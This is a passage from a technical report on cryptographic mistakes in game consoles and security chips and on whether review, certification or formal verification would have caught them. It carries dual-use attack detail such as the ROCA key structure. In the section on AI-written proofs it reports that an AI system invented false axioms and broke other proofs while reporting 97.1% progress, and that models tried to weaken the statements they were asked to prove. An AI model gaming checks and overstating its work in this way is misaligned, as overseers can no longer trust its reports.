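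VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA does not say in its guidance that any of the older algorithms has failed, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. That would be strange advice if RSA were completely broken. It could reflect a weakness that makes shorter keys less safe than people thought, or simple caution, and there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

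None of this changes the count of past breaks, since nobody is known to have opened a console or a phone by solving the mathematics. It does matter for devices still in use, because a boot ROM, unlike a web server, cannot switch to another algorithm with an update. Anyone who learned to factor 2,048-bit numbers could sign software for every Wii, including those with the corrected bootloader, without relying on a mistake by Nintendo's engineers. The NSA warns organisations buying equipment now that they may later have to replace hardware that lacks quantum-resistant protection.

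## Would expert review or certification have caught the mistakes?

Hackers and outside researchers found most of these mistakes without source code or design documents. The makers had both and could have looked for the mistakes first. Whether a review would have caught each mistake depends on how hard it was to find without already knowing it was there.

### The cheapest check in each case

The table gives the least work that would have exposed each of the best-known cryptographic mistakes on consoles and processors. The times are rough estimates for an engineer who has the code and the maker's tools.

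| Mistake | Cheapest check | Time | Knowable beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3: repeated nonce | sign two files and compare R | minutes | yes |
| Wii: hashes compared as text | try an all-zero signature on a program whose hash begins with a zero byte | an hour | yes |
| First Xbox: RC4 instead of a hash | change one byte of the bootloader and see whether it still starts | minutes | yes |
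| First Xbox, second version: TEA as a hash | ask a cryptographer, or look TEA up in a textbook | a day | yes |
| AMD: CMAC as a hash | have a cryptographer read the design, or search for the key online | a day | yes |
| Wii: keys in leftover memory | search the whole memory for the keys after switching to GameCube mode | a day | partly |

Sony needed no new research to avoid its mistake, because the rule that every signature needs a fresh nonce is part of ECDSA.

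An ordinary test would probably have missed the Wii's error. If testers had altered genuine programs at random and checked that the console refused them, it would have wrongly accepted only about one in 65,000. That required the genuine hash and the new hash both to begin with a zero byte, or to match in some even less likely way. A tester who knew how strncmp treats zero bytes could have built a failing case on purpose, and a colleague reading the code might have asked why a function for text was comparing hashes.

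Changing a byte and checking whether the console rejected it would have exposed the Xbox's RC4 mistake, because the console would have accepted almost any change. The same test would have missed the TEA mistake, because changing a single bit does change the hash. Only certain pairs of changes leave the hash the same, and finding those pairs takes someone who knows the cipher.

Random tests would not have helped AMD either, since an altered patch practically never has the same CMAC value by accident. To find the flaw, somebody had to read the design and ask who knew the key. Bachmeyer (2025) did not accept Solar Designer's defence of the example key, replying that the word "key" should have been enough of a hint that the value had to stay secret. Taylor Campbell (2025) blamed CMAC, calling it "abjectly unfit for signatures".

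Searching for the key would have exposed the flaw, although replacing the key would not have fixed it. A reviewer who finds an example key in a product can ask whether the key has to be secret. AMD should not have used a key that NIST had published if it had to be secret, and should not have used CMAC if it didn't.

Hindsight matters most for the Wii's key store. marcan and bushing found the common key and another global key, used for SD cards, written directly into the console's operating system. Nintendo knew its own keys and could have searched the memory for them. But it had blocked access to that memory in hardware, and a reviewer would have had to imagine an owner getting around the block with a pair of tweezers. Huang's work on the Xbox, published four years before the Wii went on sale, made it reasonable to expect physical tampering by hobbyists. Clearing memory that holds secrets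 is also good practice even without a particular attack in mind.

Hindsight also affects the whole table, because someone reviewing a console in 2006 would have had to pick these six checks out of hundreds. If there were 300 checks and each took half a day, one engineer would need 150 working days to do them all. That is affordable for a product that sells in the tens of millions, but someone would first have to write the list of checks.

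### Why standard tests miss a repeated nonce

Engineers usually test cryptographic code by giving it inputs from a published standard and comparing the outputs with the answers printed there. This works well for a hash or a cipher, where the same input always gives the same output.

An ECDSA signature made with a random nonce is different every time, so a known-answer test has to supply the nonce along with the key and the message. Sony's implementation used the correct equations and would have passed such a test, because the error was in the source of the nonce, which the test replaces.

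Engineers can also let the code choose its own nonce and then verify the signature. Sony's code would have passed this test too, since each signature was valid on its own. To catch the reused nonce, a test has to sign several messages and compare the signatures.

Known-answer tests also tend to use valid inputs, so they do not show whether a signature check accepts invalid signatures. Wycheproof, a public test suite that Google engineers started in 2016, collects inputs that have caused trouble in cryptographic code, including badly formed signatures. Tests of this kind would very likely have exposed the missing padding checks on the Wii and in the 3DS boot ROM, but both consoles predate the suite.

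### ROCA: a shortcut in choosing primes

Certification is a more formal kind of review. A maker pays an accredited laboratory to examine a product against a written standard, and a government body checks the laboratory's work. The main international standard is Common Criteria. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a certificate costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

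The German chip maker Infineon had certificates for chips whose software library generated RSA keys. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed how to use a flaw in the library, which became known as ROCA, to calculate the private keys from the public ones.

An RSA key starts from two large primes, p and q, whose product is the public number n. A device normally finds a prime by picking random numbers and testing them until one passes, which is slow on a smart card. Infineon's library used a shortcut, called "Fast Prime" in Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. It only tried numbers of the form

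p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

M is fixed for each key length. It is the product of the first 39 primes for a 512-bit key and of the first 126 for a 2,048-bit key. Only k and a are random. None of the primes in M can divide a number built this way, so the chip spends less time testing candidates that turn out not to be prime.

The drawback is that p has far fewer possible values. For example, if M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a prime larger than 7 can leave 48 different remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12.

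1. With k = 3 and a = 2, the formula gives p = 630 + 79 = 709.
2. With k = 1 and a = 5, it gives q = 210 + 47 = 257. Both numbers are prime.
3. The public number is n = 709 × 257 = 182,213, which leaves 143 when divided by 210. This is also one of the 12 remainders, so anyone who sees n has reason to suspect the shortcut.
4. An attacker then has at most 12 remainders to try for p.

In a real 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits, but k and a together supply only 99 random bits. An attacker guesses the remainder and calculates the rest with Don Coppersmith's 1996 method, which recovers a whole prime from about half of its bits. Nemec and colleagues reduced the number of guesses by replacing M with a smaller number that divides it. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 in rented computing time, and breaking a 2,048-bit key would cost about $40,000. The attack was not practical against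 3,072-bit keys.

Infineon had used the library since at least 2012, in chips certified under both Common Criteria and the American standard FIPS 140-2. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw. CRoCS's *Public disclosure* reports about 760,000 confirmed weak keys. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had an identity card with a weak key. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 Common Criteria certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16.

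The certification paperwork did not make the affected products easy to find. In June 2017 an Austrian company warned EU governments about two card products. The warning named the firm that had assembled the cards but not the maker of the chip. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before elections in which people could use those cards to vote online.

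ROCA was also easy to test for. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and 10 × 10 leaves 1, so every public number from the library leaves either 1 or 10. Normal keys leave each remainder from 1 to 10 equally often, and the chance that ten of them all leave 1 or 10 is about one in ten million. A tester would have had to think of dividing by small primes, but the researchers began in roughly this way. They noticed odd statistics in a large collection of exported keys and worked out the formula without seeing any code.

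According to Nemec and colleagues, Infineon supplied the library as compiled object files without the source code, even for certification, so the evaluators may have had little else to work from. Testing the random number generator would not have caught the mistake, because the generator was sound and the library lost the randomness afterwards.

### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about eighty evaluations

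A second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library lasted much longer. To compute S = (e + kR) / m, a chip has to divide by the secret nonce m. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) found that the time Infineon's code took for this step depended on the numbers involved. Someone who has the device for a few minutes can measure enough to calculate the private key later.

Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for 14 years and passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. It affects YubiKey 5 login tokens with firmware older than 5.7 and, as far as Roche knows, every Infineon security chip that runs the library. Such chips are also in passports and cars, though Roche did not test those. The attack needs expensive equipment, and Roche still considers using a vulnerable token safer than using none. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's security agency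 had to be recertified with corrected software.

This flaw was harder to foresee than ROCA. Cryptographers knew that code handling a nonce should always take the same time, and they had already attacked a related method of division. But to Roche's knowledge, nobody had attacked this version before. A laboratory that only tried known attacks could have passed the flawed code in good faith.

### What an evaluator has to examine

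Patel (2026) describes the evaluation process in *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, after about two years of doing evaluations at an American laboratory. The vendor writes a Security Target, a document that lists the security functions the product should have. The laboratory tests one version of the product, in one configuration, against that list, and does not examine anything the vendor left off.

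In the kind of evaluation that the United States uses, the search for vulnerabilities is narrower than a buyer might expect. The evaluator searches public sources for known flaws that might apply and tests for them, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. Smart cards at the highest levels have to withstand a much stronger attacker, but products with the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws passed there too. Patel's explanation is that a standard can prescribe a functional test step by step but not how to discover an unknown flaw. How deeply evaluators look depends on their skill, their curiosity and the time they have left. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory.

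Sometimes the certification documents contain a warning that nobody acts on. CRoCS traced the leaking smart cards in the Minerva attack to a certified toolbox from the chip maker Atmel. The toolbox's Security Target listed two sets of elliptic-curve functions, "secure" and "fast", and the fast ones had no protection against side channels. The card's programmers had probably used the fast ones by mistake. The card leaked its keys even though the toolbox's certificate was accurate and the card had its own certificate.

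Certification appears to have some value. Janovsky and colleagues compared the strictness of evaluations with the known vulnerabilities of certified products. Stricter evaluation had almost no correlation with the number of flaws, but a moderate correlation with lower severity. This is only a correlation, and makers who pay for stricter evaluation may also build better products. Buffer overflows were the most common flaw, as in ordinary software, accounting for 892 of 3,114.

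Vendors can also have poor incentives after someone finds a flaw. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky et al., 2024), a study of references between certified products, found that some vendors narrowed what the certificate covered instead of fixing the vulnerability. In one update, the vendor changed only the instructions, so that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off.

### Joint reviews with the source code

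Google has reviewed AMD's and Intel's confidential computing technology with both companies' help and published the results. Unlike a laboratory hired by the vendor, Google sells cloud services that run on the vendors' chips, so it has its own reasons to want flaws found.

| What Google reviewed | Published | Duration | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor (Milan) | 2022 | several months | source code, finished chips | 19 issues |
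| Intel TDX 1.0 | 2023 | nine months | source code before release | 10 vulnerabilities |
| Intel TDX 1.5 | 2026 | five months | source code, a working server | 5 vulnerabilities, 35 lesser findings |

Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* describes the AMD review as joint work by two Google security teams and AMD's own. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues ran Wycheproof against AMD's code and read the cryptography by hand (*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing*, technical report, 2022). Among other problems, they found a storage key that AMD used more than once and an encryption step with too few possible initialisation vectors, which resembles Samsung's mistake. The 19 issues ranged from misused cryptography to memory corruption, according to Forshaw (2022), and AMD fixed them.

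The first TDX review came early enough to prevent harm. SecurityWeek reports that the reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten vulnerabilities. Intel fixed nine in the code and addressed the tenth by changing its instructions for BIOS writers. It made these changes before the final release of any product with TDX, according to Google Project Zero (2023).

Version 1.5 of Intel TDX added nearly 35,000 lines of code, partly to let a running virtual machine move from one server to another. Intel says that Microsoft's researchers examined it with Intel for four months, ending with two weeks on site, and found several vulnerabilities. Google then looked at the same features and found five more. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, report that one of these five let a server's operator take over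 a protected virtual machine completely. The code was already in use, but Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the five vulnerabilities against its customers, and Intel has since fixed them.

These reviews are good evidence that experts with source code find serious errors, but weaker evidence that they find all of them, since a second expert team found five vulnerabilities after the first had finished. Google's review of AMD's Milan processors also didn't catch EntrySign, which was present in those chips at the time, because the flaw was in the microcode loader and the review covered the security processor. Shen and Qin later broke the security processor as well.

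Google's reviews are also not a fair comparison with certification. They covered a few important products with help from the maker's engineers, and they were published partly because they had gone well, while private reviews that found nothing can't be counted.

### Secrecy, outsiders and frozen code

Most makers do not invite this kind of scrutiny. Nemec and colleagues point out that Common Criteria even rewards secrecy, by giving a product a better rating if attackers would find it hard to obtain the design. Keeping Infineon's library secret probably delayed the discovery of ROCA, while Infineon's customers issued more weak keys.

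Secrecy after a discovery doesn't last long either. The ROCA team announced the flaw on 16 October 2017 but held back the method for about two weeks. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) uses the announcement as a case study of how quickly others can develop an attack from partial information.

Makers have also discouraged outsiders from reporting what they find. Marcan and bushing say they tried to tell Nintendo about leftover DVD commands, which pirates could use to run copied games, but Nintendo "responded by harassing us". They advised others not to bother. Nintendo does not seem to have published its own account. The company had some reason for distrust, because the same group had published the Wii's keys and its methods also helped pirates, but it lost a free source of warnings. Infineon, by contrast, worked with the researchers during the roughly eight months between the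 private report of ROCA and the announcement. According to SecurityWeek, AMD sent computer makers its fix for EntrySign about 45 days before the flaw became public.

Timing is a more basic obstacle for boot ROMs. A factory needs the final code before it can make the chips, so anything a reviewer finds later can only improve the next model, as with the 3DS's signature parser. Earlier reviewers may have no hardware to test on. Google's first TDX team had no machine that could run TDX. Swidowski and colleagues had one for the second review, which let them test unusual cases and build working attacks. A maker that wants reviewers to test real chips before the code is final has to pay for a trial batch and leave enough time to change the chips.

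### AI-assisted auditing

AI makes some of this work cheaper. For the second TDX review, Google's team used two ordinary Google products, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro and the document search tool NotebookLM. Swidowski and colleagues also tried two conventional programs that search code for errors, but these found little. In *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), an Intel engineer concludes that AI can help check complex products on a large scale, and Intel is considering similar methods for future products.

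It is unclear how much the AI contributed, because the team also read code by hand and wrote its own testing tools, and Intel's summary does not break down the findings by method. Both companies had an interest in praising the result, especially Google, which sells the model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and newer models are much more capable, so the review probably understates what AI could do for an auditor at the end of 2026.

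Several of the checks in the table at the start of this section look well suited to such a model. It can flag a key from a published standard or the use of strncmp on a hash, and it can cite a textbook's warning about TEA. These checks require only a full reading of the code and knowledge of the literature, which a tired engineer close to a deadline may not manage.

Attackers can use the same tools. Intel had published the TDX code, so anyone with an AI subscription could have examined it as Google did. There is little public evidence so far that attackers have used AI to break hardware protections, but Claude's part in factoring RSA-896 and in the attack on the signature scheme HAWK shows that models can already do skilled work of this kind.

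Which side gains more probably depends on whether the maker can update the code. With software such as the TDX module, the maker can check each version with the newest model before release and fix anything it missed later. With a boot ROM, the maker can use only the models available before manufacture, while attackers can try again with every better model for as long as people use the device. Even the Xbox One's boot ROM is small enough for a current model to read in one go, so the maker can check it thoroughly before manufacture with little effort, as can anyone who later extracts the code from the chip.

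## What formal verification would have proved, and what it would have missed

A review covers a limited number of questions, and a test covers a limited number of inputs. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every possible input at once. It has four parts:

- The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do.
- The model is a mathematical description of the program.
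- The proof shows that the model meets the specification. A small program called a proof checker goes through every step, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof.
- The assumptions are everything that the proof takes for granted, for example that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor carries out every instruction.

A verified device can still fail if the specification is wrong or an assumption is false.

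### The Wii's signature check as a theorem

The check that Nintendo got wrong can be specified in one sentence: the console accepts a program if and only if the decoded signature consists of the correct padding, the name of the hash algorithm and all 20 bytes of the program's hash. The "only if" rules out forgeries. Without the "if", a console that rejected every program would also meet the specification.

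Symbolic execution is one way to compare code with such a specification. A tool runs the program with unknowns in place of actual values and records the conditions for each route through the code. Let d1 to d20 be the last 20 bytes of the decoded signature, and h1 to h20 the hash that the console computed. When strncmp compares the first pair, there are three possibilities:

1. d1 and h1 differ, and the console rejects the program.
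2. d1 and h1 are both zero. The function stops and the console accepts the program.
3. d1 and h1 are equal but not zero, and the function goes on to the next pair.

The same choice arises at each pair, which gives 20 routes to rejection and 21 to acceptance. These 41 routes cover all 2^320 combinations of the two hashes. For each accepting route, the tool passes the conditions to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations, to check whether d and h can still differ. On the second route above, the only condition is that d1 and h1 are zero. The solver can therefore return d = 00 00 00 … and h = 00 01 00 …, which is a counterexample to the specification. It finds a counterexample for 19 of the 21 accepting routes, but none for the other two, because they compare all 20 pairs.

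With memcmp, the check accepts on only one path, where all 20 byte pairs are equal. The solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the comparison is correct.

The tool cannot invert SHA-1, so it treats the hash as a free value and does not produce a program with that hash. An engineer who sees the counterexample can find a program that passes the signature check in about 256 attempts. The specification also has to cover the padding. If it covered only the hash bytes, a check that used memcmp and ignored the padding would pass verification, and an attacker could still forge signatures on a device with a public exponent of 3.

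### Tools that reach this kind of mistake

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US military's research agency DARPA ran until 2016, programs competed to find, exploit and repair flaws in other software without human help. Schmidt's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* describes a practice program that copies the Wii's mistake. The program checks code for industrial machinery against a list of trusted hashes, one of which has a zero as its second byte. The comparison stops at that zero, so a forger has to match only two bytes, which takes about 65,000 attempts.

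Schmidt rated the flaw as moderately hard for a machine to find, hard to exploit and difficult to repair. He thought that automatically replacing strncmp with memcmp would stretch the technology of the time, though the fix might look obvious to a person. These ratings are a designer's predictions, so they are weak evidence that a machine could have found the flaw.

Results from real programs are stronger evidence. *Analyzing Semantic Correctness with Symbolic Execution* describes how Chau, Yahyazadeh and colleagues used symbolic execution to test 15 signature checks. A signature block has several parts whose lengths must add up to the length of the key. The researchers used a solver to find possible combinations of lengths, then built test blocks in which some bytes were fixed and others unknown. For each program, the tool produced a formula describing the blocks that the program accepts.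 If a byte is missing from the formula, the program never checks it. The researchers also traced each condition back to the line of code that caused it.

This testing led to six new entries in the CVE database. One program, strongSwan, compared only the beginning of the hash algorithm's name and accepted any bytes after it, which is close to what Nintendo did with the hash itself. Openswan's developers added one of the team's forged signatures to their own tests. The method can miss errors outside the layouts the researchers chose, so the programs that passed may still have flaws, but it found unchecked lengths like those in the 3DS boot ROM.

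The closest match to the Wii bug comes from a full proof. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, and some experimental additions, including FrodoKEM, a key exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM's code contained a function that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers by collecting all the differences in one number, diff, which is zero only if the lists are equal. It then subtracts 1, shifts the result to the right and keeps the last byte, which should be FF for equal lists and 00 for all others. The programmer had written a shift of 8 bits instead of 16.

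- If diff is 0, subtracting 1 wraps around to FFFFFFFF, and the last byte after the shift is FF, which is correct.
- If diff is 1, the result is 00, which is also correct.
- If diff is FFFF, subtracting 1 gives FFFE, and shifting that by 8 bits gives FF. The function treats two very different lists as equal.

A test that changed a single low bit would have missed the incorrect shift. The theorem the team tried to prove covers any two lists of the same length. It is false with that shift, and the tools proved it automatically after the correction.

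### What a proof would have shown in each case

The table applies the same question to the main breaks. "Succeeds" means that engineers could have completed the proof and still shipped the mistake.

| Break | Result of attempting a proof |
|---|---|
| Wii: hashes compared as text | fails, because the console accepts a block that does not match |
| 3DS: lenient parser | fails for the same reason, and a proof of memory safety fails too |
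| Switch, iPhone: USB recovery mode | a proof of memory safety fails |
| PlayStation 3: repeated nonce | succeeds for the console |
| First Xbox: TEA as a hash | succeeds if the specification prescribes TEA |
| AMD: CMAC as a hash | succeeds if the specification prescribes CMAC |
| AMD Milan: signature over encrypted firmware | succeeds for the signature check, fails for "only programs that AMD signed can run" |
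| Samsung: repeated IV | succeeds for the encryption, fails for "no IV repeats under the same key" |
| Infineon: ROCA | succeeds for "p and q are prime", fails for "all primes of this length are about equally likely" |
| Xbox 360: number checked only in part | may succeed for the source code, if the compiler caused the error |
| Xbox 360: MAC guessed byte by byte | succeeds for the comparison, fails for "the time does not depend on the secret" |
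| Wii, first Xbox: exposed keys | succeeds if the model leaves out tweezers and wiretaps |
| Xbox 360, Xbox One: glitches | succeeds, because the model assumes that every instruction runs |

Memory safety is the easiest property to require, because it means the same thing for every program. A complete proof of memory safety would have ruled out the Switch and iPhone bugs. To catch most of the cryptographic mistakes, an engineer first has to think of the right property to prove. If someone at Samsung had written down "no IV repeats under the same key", they would probably have noticed, before proving anything, that the caller could choose the IV.

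No proof about the PlayStation 3 would have revealed Sony's repeated nonce, because the mistake was in Sony's signing program, which did not run on the console. Sony would have had to verify that program, and even then the proof would have missed the mistake if the theorem treated the nonce m as an input and stated only that the output satisfies the ECDSA equations.

The Parfait research project shows what a sufficient specification looks like. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues verified a small hardware security module that makes ECDSA signatures, using a specification about 40 lines long. The device keeps a secret key and a counter, computes each nonce from both with HMAC, and increases the counter after every signature. It stops signing when the counter reaches its maximum. A program that stored one fixed nonce with each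 signing key, as Sony's apparently did, could not meet this specification.

AMD's case is harder because the code may have done what its designers intended. A useful theorem would be that nobody without AMD's private key can make a patch the processor accepts. To prove it, an engineer has to assume either that nobody can find two patches with the same CMAC value even if they know the key K, which is false, or that K stays secret. Under the second assumption, the proof would succeed and the mistake would stay hidden. But the engineer would at least have had to write down that the security of every Zen processor depended on a single shared key, which NIST had already published.

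### Verified libraries

HACL* is one of the oldest verified cryptographic libraries in wide use. Researchers and doctoral students wrote it over many years in F*, a language in which programmers can state and prove properties of their code. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which Firefox and Linux use. Another 1,800 lines of supporting C code are unverified. In nine years, the project twice found errors in its specifications, but bugs in the unverified code were more common.

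Fiat-Crypto has a narrower scope. It generates verified code for the arithmetic underlying elliptic curves, and Google uses it in its BoringSSL library. Amazon Web Services mixes methods in its AWS-LC library. Ho and colleagues report that, for ML-KEM, NIST's new key-exchange standard, the library has proofs that the core assembly routines compute the right results. For the C code, they report proofs only that it is memory-safe and has no integer overflows.

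In May 2026 Apple published proofs for ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA in its corecrypto library, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. The proofs took over 50,000 steps. They revealed that an early version of ML-DSA was missing a step, which could in rare cases have produced wrong results. Apple's existing tests had not detected the mistake. The engineers also found an error in someone else's published proof. Apple's proofs assume that the C compiler works correctly, and Apple relied on conventional testing for some ML-DSA message lengths because of a limitation in one tool.

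Microsoft's project, the largest of the recent ones, covers 16,680 lines of code in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors, with about 237,000 lines in the proof language Lean. Besides the FrodoKEM mistake, it found a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code that returned some wrong bytes when a program requested the output in several pieces. Microsoft's developers independently found that bug without a proof, by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

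Nearly all of this work is on algorithms, where the console makers made the fewest mistakes. A verified library would mostly have replaced code that already worked, although one with a complete RSA signature check would have prevented two breaks of Nintendo hardware.

### Verified devices

Proofs about whole devices come closer to what a console maker needs. Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich introduced Knox in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*. Knox compares a device's circuit and software directly with its specification, but the gap between them was too large for it to handle public-key cryptography. Parfait, published in 2024, divides that gap into steps, from the specification through C and assembly code to the circuit, and proves each step separately.

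Parfait's ECDSA device has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description. The proof for the hardware took 80 hours of computing. Swapping in a different processor took two hours of a developer's time, ten new lines of proof and 100 hours of computing. The device is slow, making 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial products. Most of the difference comes from the verified compiler, since the same code makes 8.1 signatures a second with an ordinary one. Parfait also handles only simple processors. According to the Parfait paper, fast ones such as Intel's and AMD's would need new techniques.

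OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, a small chip or part of a chip that checks a computer's first software. Chromebooks and data centres use it. In January 2026 lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* announced that free tools could now prove the correctness of OpenTitan's processor, Ibex, in under 45 minutes. The proof shows that Ibex and the official description of its instruction set always produce the same sequence of memory operations from the same inputs, with some exceptions, such as in how the processor fetches instructions. In separate work, according to the IEEE Computer Society, researchers stated a security property for OpenTitan's write-once memory, found a potential weakness and repaired it.

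A proof about the processor does not cover the software that runs on it. A processor with no bugs would still have run Nintendo's strncmp as written and accepted the same forgeries. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* explains that the boot ROM checks the signature of the next program. The designers keep the ROM as simple as possible because nobody can change it later. In case it still contains serious bugs, OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes a way to correct them on devices already in use, but advises relying on it as little as possible. Nvidia had a similar mechanism for the Switch's chip but closed it before the consoles left the factory.

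Caliptra, another open root of trust, is meant to be built into data-centre processors, including graphics chips. It reuses much of OpenTitan's design but has a different processor core, so the Ibex proof does not apply to it.

### The dispute over libcrux

Bugs can also remain in code beside the verified code, or in the proofs themselves. In 2026 this was the subject of a public dispute over libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen that includes code from HACL*. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that Cryspen had not verified. One of them, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit message counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which made the library reuse nonces.

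The other four were in specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, explains three of them. It refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. One was in an ML-KEM step that multiplies a number x by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds. The correct way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing, then drop the remainder. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs to a different step. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, when the answer should be 0.

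Cryspen's program computed this step correctly but its specification did not, so any attempt to prove that the two matched would have failed. Nobody noticed because the build settings made the proof checker accept that part without a proof, although the documentation listed it as verified. Another theorem wrongly stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit. It was in a file that the settings skipped by default because checking it was slow.

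Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, had replied to earlier criticism that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, and that the known bugs were in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code. That is partly true even of the later findings, since Symbolic Software itself says the error was in the specification rather than the program. But it is a poor defence of the documentation, because users had reason to trust proofs that the checker had never checked.

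Both sides had commercial interests. Symbolic Software performs security audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. The firm's tone was hostile, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Cryspen intended to issue security advisories for all releases with bug fixes from February 2026, according to its *Security Policy*. Bhargavan conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified library, but also found that the two projects differed greatly in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change.

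### Timing and glitches

The Xbox 360's MAC comparison always gave the right answer but still leaked the MAC through its timing. The proofs behind most verified libraries would not rule out such a leak. Ho and colleagues wrote their code so that its running time should not depend on secrets, but they proved only that its results are correct. Microsoft uses separate tests to check the finished program for leaks. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn carefully written code into code that branches on a secret. The processor can also cause leaks. Multiplication on the Cortex-M3, a common ARM chip, takes longer for some numbers than for others, so even HACL* could leak there, according to Athalye and colleagues.

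Parfait deals with timing by comparing the real device with an imitation. The imitation runs the same circuit with dummy secrets and can get correct answers only by querying the specification. The proof shows that someone watching the device's wires at every clock cycle cannot tell the two apart. If a MAC comparison stopped at the first wrong byte, the real device would answer at a different time from the imitation and the proof would fail, even if the compiler had introduced the early stop.

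Parfait's model excludes power use, electromagnetic emissions and other physical effects. It also assumes that the circuit works as designed, and a voltage pulse stops it from doing so. A proof that the Xbox 360's code rejects every wrong hash would have been correct, but the reset glitch would still have worked.

Engineers can include simple glitches in the model. For example, they might require that the console reject a forged program even if the processor skips any one instruction. A single comparison followed by a single jump would usually fail this test, but two independent checks could pass it. The proof would still cover only the faults in the model. The Xbox One attack needed two glitches, and the second disturbed a copying operation, so a proof against one skipped instruction would not have ruled it out. lowRISC's *News* page advertises OpenTitan as hardened against fault injection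 and side channels, but the correctness proof for Ibex does not establish this.

### What AI-written proofs cost

Until recently, few companies could afford any of this. The developers of curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library used in Signal, needed three people and five months of focused work to verify it. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that produced a new proof for the library in 11.4 hours for $467. People still supplied the top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts. The researchers kept the model from looking up the original proof, but it might have seen that proof during training. They also verified a widely used implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 for which no proof had existed.

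An earlier version of the system shows why the checking has to be strict. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented, nearly all of them false, and that five others broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The instructions forbade both, but no program enforced those rules. A program did enforce the rule against altering the specifications, and they stayed unchanged. The researchers then added automatic checks for new axioms and for broken proofs elsewhere in the library. Starting fresh, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45.

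Microsoft's experience is similar. At the start of the project, proving one mathematical layer of ML-KEM took about six months. By September 2026, an AI agent took about a week to specify, program and verify an entire new algorithm, and human review took a few more days. Ho and colleagues put the cost at a few dollars per line of code. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and cost 2.5 times less. The models still tried to weaken the statements they had to prove.

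At $3 a line, the AI's share of the work on 5,000 lines of start-up code would cost $15,000, much less than a typical Common Criteria certificate. The real figure would probably be higher, because Microsoft's tools do not support raw pointers or several processors working at once, which code that controls a USB port or sets up a chip often needs. The estimate also leaves out the experts' time. AI can help remove some of the assumptions, though. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler with occasional help.

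The effort required has fallen least for the specification. Microsoft's specifications are about a sixth as long as the code, and people have to compare them with the published standards line by line. No standard would have helped with a mistake like AMD's, because the designers had to decide what an attacker might know. *ShannonProver* (2026) applies AI agents to proofs of this kind, which show that a cryptographic design is secure under stated assumptions. The agents did a substantial part of the proving, but experts still wrote the specifications and defined the concepts that the proofs needed.

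## What the record predicts for AI-chip controls written to a deadline

Specifications, reviews and proofs all take time, and a legal deadline can leave little of it. The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another country barred from having them. Like a console's protection, such a control works against the wishes of some chip owners. The US government and Nvidia have each tried to restrict a chip in this way before, and in both cases a mistake let owners escape the restriction.

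### Clipper: a checksum that took 42 minutes to match

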